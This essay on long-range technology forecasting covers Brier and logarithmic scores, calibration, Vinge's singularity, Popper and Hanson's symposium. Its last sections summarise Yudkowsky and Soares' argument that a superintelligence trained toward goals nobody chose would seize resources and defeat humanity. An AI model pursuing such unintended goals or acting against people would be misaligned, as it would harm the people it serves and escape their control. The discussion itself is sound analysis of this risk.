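# Can the future be forecast once machines far exceed human ability? Predictability and confidence in long-range technology forecasts

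## Long-range forecasts, confidence and machines beyond human ability

Long-range technology forecasting is the attempt to predict, ten or more years ahead, what people will be able to build and roughly when. Climate policy, nuclear waste disposal and research funding involve planning that far ahead, and arguments about them often depend on unstated assumptions about the future, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009).

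For nearly all the history of long-range technology forecasting, people did the inventing. Some writers expect that to change with superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human ability in nearly all intellectual work. If such systems take over research, they may discover things no person would have thought of, and do so faster than people could. Would that make uncertainty about technology different in kind, or only greater, and do forecasters allow for it?

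If uncertainty grows only in degree, a forecaster can respond by widening the range of dates and moving the odds closer to even, but no range is wide enough for a new kind of uncertainty.

The uncertainty of the future is separate from how well forecasters describe it. Nobody can predict the roll of a fair die, but someone who gives each face a one-in-six chance has described the uncertainty correctly. Likewise, the future of technology may be very uncertain while forecasters describe it correctly, or fairly predictable while they are much too confident. Forecasters may also be biased in one direction. If they always expect inventions later than they come, becoming less confident will not by itself correct the bias.

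Bostrom quotes Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who argued that preparing for the future takes a capacity to learn, attention to the present and resilient institutions, and that predictability is irrelevant. Bostrom replied that each of these depends on prediction. Learning from experience, for example, is useless unless past lessons will still apply. He holds that "predictability is a matter of degree" and need not decrease the further ahead one looks. A traveller's position an hour into a journey may be hard to predict even when it is almost certain that she will have arrived after five hours.

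### What a probability forecast claims

Suppose a forecaster gives fusion power a 70% chance of reaching the grid by 2045. Neither outcome would prove her wrong, so we can only judge her probabilities over many forecasts. Of all the events to which she gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. This match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. The term means the same in other fields, as in *Algorithmic Monitoring* (2026), a paper on stress in financial markets.

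A scoring rule grades each forecast once the outcome is in. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the probability, and square the result. Lower is better. If fusion arrives by 2045, the 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it does not, the score is (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. Half of that now commonly goes by the same name, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes.)

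The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For the 70% fusion forecast, it is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if fusion arrives and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it does not. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits and measures how much information the outcome carried for someone holding that forecast, according to *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018). The Brier and logarithmic scores diverge near certainty. A forecaster who said 99% and was wrong gets 0.98 on the Brier score, where the worst possible score is 1, and 4.61 on the logarithmic score. If she had said 100%, her logarithmic score would have been infinite.

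Both rules are strictly proper, which means that forecasters can expect their best score only by stating the probability they really believe. A rule that used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome as the penalty would lack this property. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 70%, but only 0.30 for forecasting 100%. If the difference is squared, the expected penalties are 0.21 for forecasting 70% and 0.30 for forecasting 100%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains a different weakness in marking forecasts simply right or wrong. The mark depends only on which side of 50% the forecast fell, so forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same mark.

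### Too sure, or leaning one way

In a hypothetical example, four forecasters answer the same twenty questions, each about whether an invention will arrive by a certain year. Ten of the inventions are good prospects and ten are long shots. Seven of the good prospects and three of the long shots arrive in time.

| Forecaster | Says for good prospects | Says for long shots | Arrivals expected | Arrivals | Mean Brier score | Mean logarithmic score |
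|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 70% | 30% | 10 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 10% | 10 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Biased towards "late" | 50% | 30% | 8 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Says 50% to everything | 50% | 50% | 10 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

An overconfident forecaster states less uncertainty than her record warrants. For example, she says 90% where 70% would have been right, and 10% where 30% would have been right. If she makes ten forecasts of each kind, she expects ten arrivals and gets ten. Her errors on the two groups cancel, so she has no directional bias. But her overconfidence leaves her with a Brier score no better than that of someone who always says 50%, even though she, unlike him, can distinguish likely arrivals from unlikely ones.

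The biased forecaster has the opposite problem. He expects eight arrivals but ten come, so he tends to expect change too late. Yet he never claims more certainty than the record supports, because 50% is as uncertain as a forecast can be and his 30% figure was correct. He needs to raise his probabilities, and telling him to be humbler would not help.

The Brier score splits exactly into a part for calibration and a part for refinement, which reflects how well a forecaster sorts events that will happen from events that won't. The overconfident forecaster's probabilities are off by 0.2, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to her score, and the other 0.21 is refinement. The man who says 50% to everything has perfect calibration, and his entire score of 0.25 comes from poor refinement. So calibration is valuable but fairly easy to achieve. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that calibration by the Brier score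 carries over to every other proper rule with bounded scores, but refinement scores under different rules need not move together.

The overconfident forecaster gets a worse logarithmic score than the noncommittal one. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that this pattern is general. When two forecasts miss the true probability of a likely event by the same amount, one too high and one too low, the less confident forecast gets the better logarithmic score. Under the Brier score, the two do equally well.

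Forecasts of dates can go wrong in the same two ways. If a forecaster gives ten date ranges with 80% confidence in each, about eight of the events should fall inside their ranges. If only four do, with three events coming before their ranges and three after, the ranges are too narrow but in the right place. If eight fall inside, nearly all in the early half, and the other two come before their ranges, the ranges are wide enough but too late.

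In practice, twenty questions are too few to show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance, there is still about a 15% chance that five or fewer will happen, by luck alone. Calibration is even harder to judge for long-range forecasters, because each answer takes ten years or more to arrive.

### Good, Vinge and the singularity

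Most readers learned of the doubt about forecasting past superintelligence from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, discusses two predecessors. One was John von Neumann, who, as the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam remembered, talked of ever faster progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress.

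The other was I. J. Good, the British statistician who had proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

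Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He named the event the Singularity, a point where "our old models must be discarded", and reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

Good's forecast is easier to score than Vinge's. Good's "more probable than not" means a probability above 50%, and the century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, so his Brier score on that question is at least 0.25. We can't calculate the exact score because he never gave an exact probability. One miss at slightly better than even odds is almost no evidence that Good was overconfident. Vinge's range still has about four years to run, but "surprised" could mean a 10% or a 30% chance of falling outside it, and no scoring rule applies until someone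 decides which.

In this debate, "optimist" can mean someone who expects a singularity soon or someone who expects it to be good, and many people fit only one of these descriptions. Vinge wrote of his own "rampant technological optimism" and expected the event soon, but he said the period after it could be "pretty bad", with human extinction among the possibilities. Below, "optimist" means someone who expects a singularity soon, whatever they think it will bring. Optimists need not be certain. In a mailing-list post of September 1998, Vinge ranked his scenarios by likelihood and put "no Singularity" second, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of very large software.

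### Three claims under one name

By then the word "singularity" had begun to take on different meanings. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, later counted nine in the literature. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) lists some writers who use the word for runaway acceleration and others who use it for the point where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to clarify the idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he describes inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them.

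Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen, divided the idea of a singularity into three claims in his comment. Verticality is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that people will create artificial intelligence beyond the human level. Unpredictability is the claim that past some point people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom complained that nobody could tell whether all three belonged to the definition. If the first two came true and the third failed, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or one that Vinge had misdescribed.

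The claims about verticality, superintelligence and unpredictability concern different things, so one can be true without the others. Verticality concerns speed. If a century's worth of ordinary research arrived in a single year, a forecaster who knew what the century would bring would also know what the year would bring. The claim about superintelligence concerns ability, and a very able agent may be easy to predict in some respects, especially if its goals are known. The philosopher David Chalmers also separated two ideas about growth, pointing out that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion are logically independent. Chalmers (2010) credits the speed argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Unpredictability requires neither rapid progress nor superintelligence, since, as Sandberg remarks, experts are usually weak at long-term forecasting "even without singularities".

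Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, which makes him an optimist in the sense used above. He also thought superintelligence could bring extremely rapid change. But he doubted Unpredictability, and thought it unfortunate that some people had included it in the definition of the singularity. In a mailing-list exchange titled *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) had suggested keeping "singularity" for the event and calling the limit of prediction "the horizon". He noted that if the limit defines the event, then the singularity does not occur for anyone who makes a meaningful prediction about what lies past it, however wild the changes.

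Rejecting Unpredictability commits a person to little. By the standard of Bostrom's 2009 essay, the future is somewhat predictable if we can rule out even one scenario, or if we have grounds for thinking one outcome more likely than another. A forecaster can meet this standard and still know almost nothing useful about the year 2060, or be badly overconfident.

In his replies, Vinge called Verticality only a plausible side effect of superintelligence and softened his central claim, saying that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. This is still a difference in kind, but a much weaker claim than that the future is unknowable. The concession largely satisfied Hanson, who then saw speed as the remaining dispute. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity – Clarifying Timing Claims*, wrote that most thoughtful people accept that humanity's descendants could become almost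 unimaginable over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted singularity thinkers into three schools and observed that their core claims support one another, while their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, nobody can consistently read the arrival dates of future technologies off a smooth curve that runs past the human level and also maintain that nothing past that level can be predicted.

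### Five views

Vinge and those who follow him hold that superhuman intelligence makes the future unknowable, because anyone who could foresee everything such a mind would do would have to be as intelligent as it is. Others agree that the individual actions of such a mind are unpredictable but think the outcome can be predicted, much as a novice playing a chess champion cannot guess the next move but can be fairly sure of losing. Trend forecasters expect the patterns they have measured, such as growth in computing power, to continue past the human level. Some doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, because improvements get harder to find once the easy ones are gone. Other critics argue that nobody has a sound basis for assigning any probability to an event without precedent.

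## The view that superhuman intelligence makes the future unknowable

Vinge starts his argument by comparing people with other animals. Animals adapt through natural selection, which tries out solutions in the world itself and takes generations. People can try out solutions in their heads, which Vinge estimated lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that machines able to run such trials faster still would begin an era as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

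Speed alone would not make the future unknowable. Vinge called a mind like a person's that simply runs faster "weak superhumanity", and complained that most speculation about superintelligence considered only this kind. He doubted that speed could achieve everything, and asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He called a better kind of mind "strong superhumanity". He found it hard to say what such a mind would be like, but guessed that it could exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, so that parts of a self could merge, split or change size to suit a problem. He suspected that even good and evil would stop making sense for such minds, because both ideas assume separate minds that stay the same.

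Vinge's best-known comparison, between people and goldfish, came after the 1993 essay, which used rabbits, robins and chimpanzees. He liked to say in interviews that if a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, Twain would understand it within a day or two, but nobody could ever explain it to a goldfish. On this view, people can understand the changes that ordinary inventions bring, even great ones, but could not understand those that superhuman intelligence would bring. When the journalist Kevin Kelly asked him about the word "singularity" in *Singular Visionary* (1995), Vinge answered that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in another interview that the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity".

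The words "on our side" limit the claim. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes a 2008 interview in which Vinge recalled using the term "singularity" at an AI conference in 1982. The roboticist Hans Moravec told him there that he agreed with everything except the word. Moravec said that anyone who took part in the change would find it smooth, and that he intended to take part. Vinge accepted that his claim might not matter if people became more intelligent along the way. He was therefore saying that people with today's minds, including anyone making a forecast now, cannot understand the period after the singularity, though more intelligent people might.

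### Predicting a smarter agent

A comparison with goldfish is not a proof. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offered one. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, assumes that prediction is possible and derives a contradiction. Spelled out a little more fully than he does, the argument runs:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
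2. That person can then make the same decisions, by working out what the superintelligence would do and doing it.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is more intelligent than any person.
5. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Yampolskiy connects this with what AI researchers call Vinge's Principle, that a lesser intelligence cannot accurately predict all the decisions of a greater one. The principle does not rule out predicting some of those decisions, or even nearly all of them. For example, a beginner can predict a chess champion's move with certainty when the champion's king is in check and has only one legal move.

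She can also predict a machine's actions very well and still be far less capable than it is. Suppose she guesses a chess program's next move correctly 90% of the time. If she tried to match the program by playing the moves she predicted, she would have about a 1.5% chance of getting through forty moves without a wrong guess (0.9⁴⁰), and one wrong guess can lose a game.

So the proof rules out exact and complete prediction, but not probabilistic prediction. Yampolskiy agrees, writing that unpredictability "does not imply that better-than-random statistical analysis is impossible", only that there is a limit to how well it can do. He suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the distance between a forecaster's beliefs before and after she sees what happened. If she gave a move one chance in 32 and the program plays it, her beliefs about that move shift by 5 bits, which is also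 her logarithmic score. But this measure requires prior probabilities, so it cannot apply to a future for which she has none.

Yampolskiy proposes, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. He gives no measurements to support this, and the king in check is a counterexample, since a forced move surprises nobody however wide the gap. Intelligence is also only one of the things that make behaviour hard to predict. Yampolskiy observes that a program less capable than people overall can still baffle them if it searches among options they find hard to think about.

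The results Yampolskiy cites on the limits of prediction apply to very simple programs as well as intelligent ones. By Rice's theorem in computer science, no single procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will behave in some particular way. Stephen Wolfram argued that for some processes, the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. Neither result rules out predicting the broad outline. Yampolskiy reports work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They could build simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour even where there was no shortcut to predicting the details.

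A more serious problem for probability forecasts is that a superintelligence may do things that are not on the forecaster's list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, has studied this as "strong cognitive uncontainability". An agent has this property if it knows facts that people do not, and can use them in strategies that people would not recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance. Some who expect superintelligence to have this property argue from history that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth would do, although both were human.

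If a tenth-century shipwright were asked how people might one day cross an ocean within a day, he might divide his probability among bigger sails, more oars and better hulls. Because he would not think of the jet engine, he would in effect give it a probability of zero, and his logarithmic score would be infinitely bad. He could avoid this by reserving, say, 40% for "something I have not thought of". That forecast would be better, and might even be calibrated, but it would contain no information about jet engines. He could still give a probability that people would one day make the crossing by some means.

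### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Well before Vinge wrote, the philosopher Karl Popper had built a general argument on the shipwright's difficulty, which has nothing to do with machines. Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that social science can discover where history is going, and Marxism was his main target. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he wrote in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* that his older arguments had shown historicism to be a poor method but had not refuted it. He now believed he had a refutation "for strictly logical reasons".

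Popper's argument starts from the premise that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, which hardly anyone disputes. His second premise is that people cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how their scientific knowledge will grow. From these premises he concluded that people cannot predict the future course of history.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. Popper's informal reason was that we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. If a chemist could say today exactly what she will discover next year, she would already have discovered it. He also claimed to have formally proved that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it can obtain them only by doing the work, which is too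 late for a prediction.

Unlike Vinge's argument, Popper's applies to a superintelligence as much as to a person, so a superintelligence could not know its own future discoveries in advance either. But Popper's argument only covers predictors forecasting themselves. An outsider who already knows more can predict what others will discover, much as a teacher can foresee what a class will have learned by June. People would not have this advantage in Vinge's scenario, because they would know less than the machines.

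The argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but people can still forecast a good deal, including whether the discovery will be made and roughly when. When scientists began the Human Genome Project in 1990, none of them could have written out the sequence of human DNA, but they planned to have it within fifteen years and announced its completion in 2003. Similarly, a doctor can give a new drug a 20% chance of passing its trial without knowing the result, and others can check whether her probabilities are calibrated over many such drugs.

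Popper allowed some social prediction. He accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and said he had refuted prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence events. A Marxist might defend Marx's predictions on the same grounds. Mises Wire notes the objection that Popper misread Marx, because Marx pointed to tendencies and never said they were inevitable. A forecast that assigns a probability to a tendency is not the kind of prediction Popper refuted.

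Popper's argument suggests that superintelligence would increase uncertainty. If machines produced a century's discoveries in a few years, forecasts for those years would depend on far more unknown discoveries than is usual for a period that short. But the argument applied equally well in 1900, so it gives no reason to expect a new kind of uncertainty. Vinge's wall requires the further assumption that people could not even understand the discoveries, an assumption his critics disputed in 1998.

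### Replies in the 1998 symposium

In his own comment for the symposium he edited, Hanson disputed the comparison with goldfish. He thought goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they cannot think abstractly about anything. For him, the important distinction was between creatures with only special skills and creatures with general language, who can express and reason about a vast range of claims. Since people already have general language, he argued, the gap between them and a superintelligence need not resemble the gap between a fish and a person. He pointed out that researchers had learned much about quantum computers after only a few years of taking them seriously, and that groups of people already run systems too complex for any one member to grasp. He saw the future as "a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than a wall, though he conceded that new kinds of mind might thicken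 the fog somewhat.

This is a good reply about understanding, but forecasters need more than understanding. Mark Twain, Vinge's own example, could have understood a smartphone once somebody explained it to him, but he could not have predicted one in 1900. A person with enough paper and patience could also work through any computer program by hand, but the result would not be a forecast if the work took longer than the events. People might therefore be able to follow nearly everything a superintelligence explained to them and still foresee very little of it.

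People can also predict things they don't understand. Hal Finney, a programmer in the mailing-list discussion, took up the comparison between people and insects. Butterflies know nothing of human thoughts, but they avoid large animals, including people, which is usually wise. Lice and cockroaches do very well around people. These insects' instincts amount to a crude model of the world that is right about the few things that matter to them. Finney concluded that people might likewise be able to predict some simple facts about superintelligences whose thoughts were far beyond them.

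But natural selection had shaped the instincts of Finney's insects over a very long time in a world full of large animals. The dodo, which had lived without large predators, did not flee from sailors and was extinct within a century of their arrival. People have no such history with superintelligence, so the dodo may be the closer comparison.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist, thought it "ridiculous" to say that no useful predictions were possible about a world dominated by AI, even if they would be much less reliable than before. He took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and wrote that an event is predictable if we do not assign equal probabilities to all the possible outcomes. For example, nobody could be certain before the 1996 American presidential election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who had followed the campaign could give Clinton a very high probability.

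Nielsen's main suggestion was to work out what even a dominant AI could not do. Under special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that nobody ever will. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. They used only physics known since the 1920s, so people may be able to discover further limits in theories they already have. Other limits come from mathematics. Nielsen mentioned Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous logic circuit given only a compressed description of it. Mathematicians have proved that no conventional method can solve it efficiently, however intelligent the machine using it.

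These exclusions are about as secure as any forecast of the distant future can be, but they are not very informative. Nielsen said that such constraints were arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, since such forecasts go badly even for present-day society. Knowing that no one in 2060 will send messages faster than light does not help anyone decide where to build a power station. Limits are also reliable only where someone has proved them or tested them very thoroughly. If experts merely suspect that something is impossible, a superintelligence might prove them wrong.

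Bostrom's complaint was of a different sort. He pointed out that the claim goes beyond saying that people do not know what lies past the singularity: it says that such knowledge cannot be had. Someone who really believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity turn out well, because she would have no idea how anything she did now would affect it. (He also offered some predictions of his own, chiefly from the goals a superintelligence would have.)

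This makes the claim very hard to live by, though not necessarily false, and Vinge himself did not live by it. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that people have the freedom to set the initial conditions, though it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. He passed on a warning that using technology to make individual people smarter would create a sinister elite. He even recommended thinking about strong superhumanity as a way to make "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world", which suggests he did not believe that world was completely unknowable.

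### What Vinge kept

In his replies to the commentators, Vinge noted that more of them had attacked unknowability than any other part of his view. In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that machines could equal human minds at all. He told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against the idea that a human-level mind can understand higher ones in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he was prepared to defend the "mild form", his softened claim that progress would become less understandable, which he thought "still very credible".

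He also described how Hanson might turn out to be right. Self-awareness is probably a small part of what goes on in a person's mind, and the same might be true of a superintelligence. It might then resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition, making ordinary-sounding decisions based on a vast amount of unconscious work. People could probably imagine what such a creature was like, but they would still have trouble predicting its intuitions.

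Vinge had long preferred to think about the future in scenarios. In a message that Hanson forwarded to the mailing list, Vinge remarked that it was foolish to bet, then ranked some scenarios by likelihood. He put a very sudden takeoff spread across many small networked computers first and no singularity second. Two scenarios tied for third: intelligence amplification, in which technology makes people smarter, and "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines gradually merge into something like a single organism.

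Vinge suggested how people might tell which scenario they were in. He invented a law for the scenario with no singularity, though he didn't claim it was true. Under this law, the best possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so going from a thousand machines to two thousand would help no more than going from one to two. If engineers kept trying to specify large systems step by step, Vinge would bet against a singularity. If they turned to less predictable, more biological methods, he would expect one, and he thought that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. Engineers now train their most capable AI systems on data instead of writing out the rules, which is fairly close to what he said would point to a singularity.

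By Nielsen's standard, anyone who ranks scenarios is making a prediction. But Vinge's ranking mostly concerns how superhuman intelligence might arrive, and his strongest claims were about the world afterwards. In the same message he insisted that his view left the form of that world entirely open. Someone can consistently think one route more likely than another while having little idea where they lead. Hanson, however, concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and he gave up trying to hold the discussion to anything more specific.

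Vinge kept using the strong wording. A few days later, in another message that Hanson passed on, he wrote that the change would very likely be as great as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or goldfish. In 2008 he told Orban that he was probably more convinced than most people that nobody can see past the event. In *a chat with vernor vinge* (Ottinger, 2011), he called the consequences "essentially unknowable". He never found the argument he had lacked in 1998, so the strong claim is best treated as his intuition.

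The mild claim is much easier to defend. Until now, forecasters have been able to ask inventors about their work. Inventors are often wrong, but they can explain what they are working on, so a forecaster can learn that a reactor design exists or that a drug has reached trials. If superintelligences took over research, the best-informed researchers would no longer be human, and people might hear of a line of work only after it had succeeded. A forecaster who expects this has reason to reserve more probability for outcomes she cannot describe. Vinge's argument does not establish how much more, and it gives her no reason to move her dates earlier or later.

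## The view that the outcome is predictable though the steps are not

A novice playing chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, cannot guess most of its moves, but she can be nearly certain that she will lose. Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure that it will reach its goal. He named it after Vinge, but he uses the idea to argue against the claim that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

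The entry *Vinge's Principle* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, explains that as a chess program improves, people become surer of the result and less sure of the next move. Yampolskiy's proof is consistent with this, because in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) he applies it only to specific actions. He thinks these would stay unpredictable even to someone who knew the system's final goals.

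### Stockfish and a random player

In *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 post, Yudkowsky asked what a weak chess player expects to see when he believes that the former world champion Garry Kasparov is better than his opponent, a lesser grandmaster. The weak player can only guess the best move he can find himself, so in any given position he would guess the same move for either man. Yudkowsky's answer was that the weak player expects Kasparov to win.

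Suppose that before each of Stockfish's moves, a spectator writes down a probability for every legal move. White has twenty legal moves at the start of the game, so a spectator who knows nothing about chess can give each one 5%. Her forecasts will be perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the twenty moves will happen, but they don't distinguish likely moves from unlikely ones. Now suppose a second program replaces Stockfish and picks each move at random according to her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet she should expect Stockfish to win and the random program to lose.

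A spectator should also react differently to a surprising move from each program. Suppose a better-informed spectator gives a combined 5% probability on each turn to moves that look like blunders to her. Over forty moves, the random program will play about two of them, with an 87% chance of playing at least one, and a good opponent will punish most of them. But if Stockfish plays a move that looks like a blunder, she has probably missed something and should take the move as a sign that Stockfish is doing better than she thought.

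Yampolskiy opens his 2019 paper with a remark by Yudkowsky that contrasts the "creative unpredictability" of intelligence with the noisy unpredictability of a random number generator. So even if a superintelligence is unpredictable, people may still be able to forecast what it will achieve. To do so, they need some reason to think it will choose its actions well.

A forecast of the result can contain information that forecasts of the moves lack, even though chess has no dice or hidden cards and every result follows from the moves. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain why in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. The rules determine every possible game, but neither people nor Stockfish can work out all their consequences. A spectator who could follow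 every line of play to its end could calculate the likely winner from her forecasts of the moves. Since she can't, she has to forecast the winner on other grounds, chiefly Stockfish's past results.

Standard probability theory is poorly suited to cases where someone can predict an outcome but not the steps, because it assumes that people already know everything that follows from what they know. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses the trouble this causes for an AI that has to trust a smarter future version of itself. Under that assumption, an AI that knew its future self would act rationally would also know exactly what that self would do. Researchers want a theory that allows the trust without the exact knowledge, but so far they have one only for limited kinds of decision-making. Trust without good grounds can go badly wrong. For example, an AI that assumes its future self will do a job may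 put the job off forever.

### From an advantage to a probability

In chess the missing theory hardly matters, because players have a long record of results and a formula for using it. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised a rating system that the World Chess Federation adopted in 1970. Each player has a rating based on past games. If a player's rating is D points above her opponent's, then

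expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With equal ratings, D is 0 and the expected score is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. A lead of 400 rating points gives 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01) = 0.99. Over 100 games, the weaker player can expect to score about 9 points when trailing by 400 and about 1 when trailing by 800.

A draw counts as half a point, so a player's chance of winning can be lower than their expected score. An expected score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses over 100 games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. A champion's chances against Stockfish also can't be worked out by subtracting one rating from the other. Human and engine ratings come from separate groups of players that now rarely play each other, so they are not on a common scale.

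The formula is least reliable for very uneven matches. The World Chess Federation uses a table based on a slightly different curve, which agrees closely with the formula when the rating gap is small. At a gap of 677 points, the table gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.99 and the formula gives 0.98, so the weaker player's expected score is twice as high under the formula. If the choice of curve matters this much in a game with such a long record, a forecaster should be wary of very high confidence about contests that have never taken place.

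### Bostrom's tracks

No one has observed how a superintelligence behaves, so a forecaster who wants to predict what outcome one would bring about has to start from its goals. Bostrom did this in his comment for Hanson's 1998 symposium, predicting that a superintelligence would begin colonising space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. His prediction committed him to rejecting Vinge's suggestion that people see no alien civilisations because advanced ones are too strange to interact with.

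Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent superintelligences competing with each other, but he thought that if there were, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. Economists make similar forecasts about people. When a metal is cheaper in one city than in another, they can predict that traders will narrow the gap, even if they can't predict which traders will do it or how.

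Bostrom called his main proposal the track hypothesis. A superintelligence with advanced technology could shape the world largely as it wished, so its values would determine what the world became. He suggested listing the values that influential people are likely to hold when someone creates the first superintelligence. For each value, some arrangement of matter would satisfy it best, and he predicted that the world would settle into one of these arrangements. Once events were on a track toward one of them, they would stay on it until they got there.

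A forecaster who accepts the hypothesis can divide her probability among a fairly small number of tracks and ignore the countless ways events could unfold along each one. Bostrom admitted that the forecaster might still know little about the outcome. If the dominant value were pleasure, for example, she would have to work out what a universe containing as much pleasure as possible would look like, and she might be unable to imagine living in it.

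The hypothesis holds only if the builders can choose the superintelligence's values. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, and that it would not later change its most fundamental ones. He could imagine one that cared only about turning the universe into park benches, but could not see why anybody would build it. Yudkowsky and Soares now think that developers would get something like this, because training can produce goals that nobody chose. If they are right, a list of the values that influential people hold may well leave out those the superintelligence ends up with.

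### Hard calls and easy calls

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares begin by separating hard calls from easy calls. Predicting which numbers a lottery will draw is a hard call, but predicting that your ticket will lose is an easy one. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it lands in hot water, but anybody can predict that the ice will melt. They hold that successful forecasting consists of finding the easy calls.

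AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out an argument that the outcome of building a superintelligence is predictable. Developers do not write an AI's goals into it. They adjust billions of numbers until it behaves as they want, and the resulting goals may differ from the intended ones once the AI has new options. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, but people went on to invent sucralose, which tastes sweet and contains none. A superintelligence with some equally odd goal would take the resources it needed, much as people clear forests where orangutans live without wishing them harm. People would lose the resulting conflict, though how they would lose is hard to predict.

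The outcomes for the ice cube and Stockfish are predictable for different reasons. Ice melts without anything steering its molecules, because nearly every way they could move ends in melted ice. Stockfish wins because it finds the rare series of moves that beat a good opponent. Yudkowsky and Soares use both kinds of reasoning. They treat an AI's goals like the ice cube, since they think almost any goal would end badly for people, and they treat a conflict between the AI and people like a game against Stockfish. The first argument fails if training makes harmless goals far more likely than the rest, and the second fails if the AI's advantage is too small.

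An easy call may also lack a date. Kraus notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that someone will eventually develop superintelligence, but spend little time on when. Nobody can score such a forecast as wrong, since it may still come true later. Their claim that superintelligence would cause human extinction is easier to test in principle, because it would be wrong if someone built a superintelligence and people survived.

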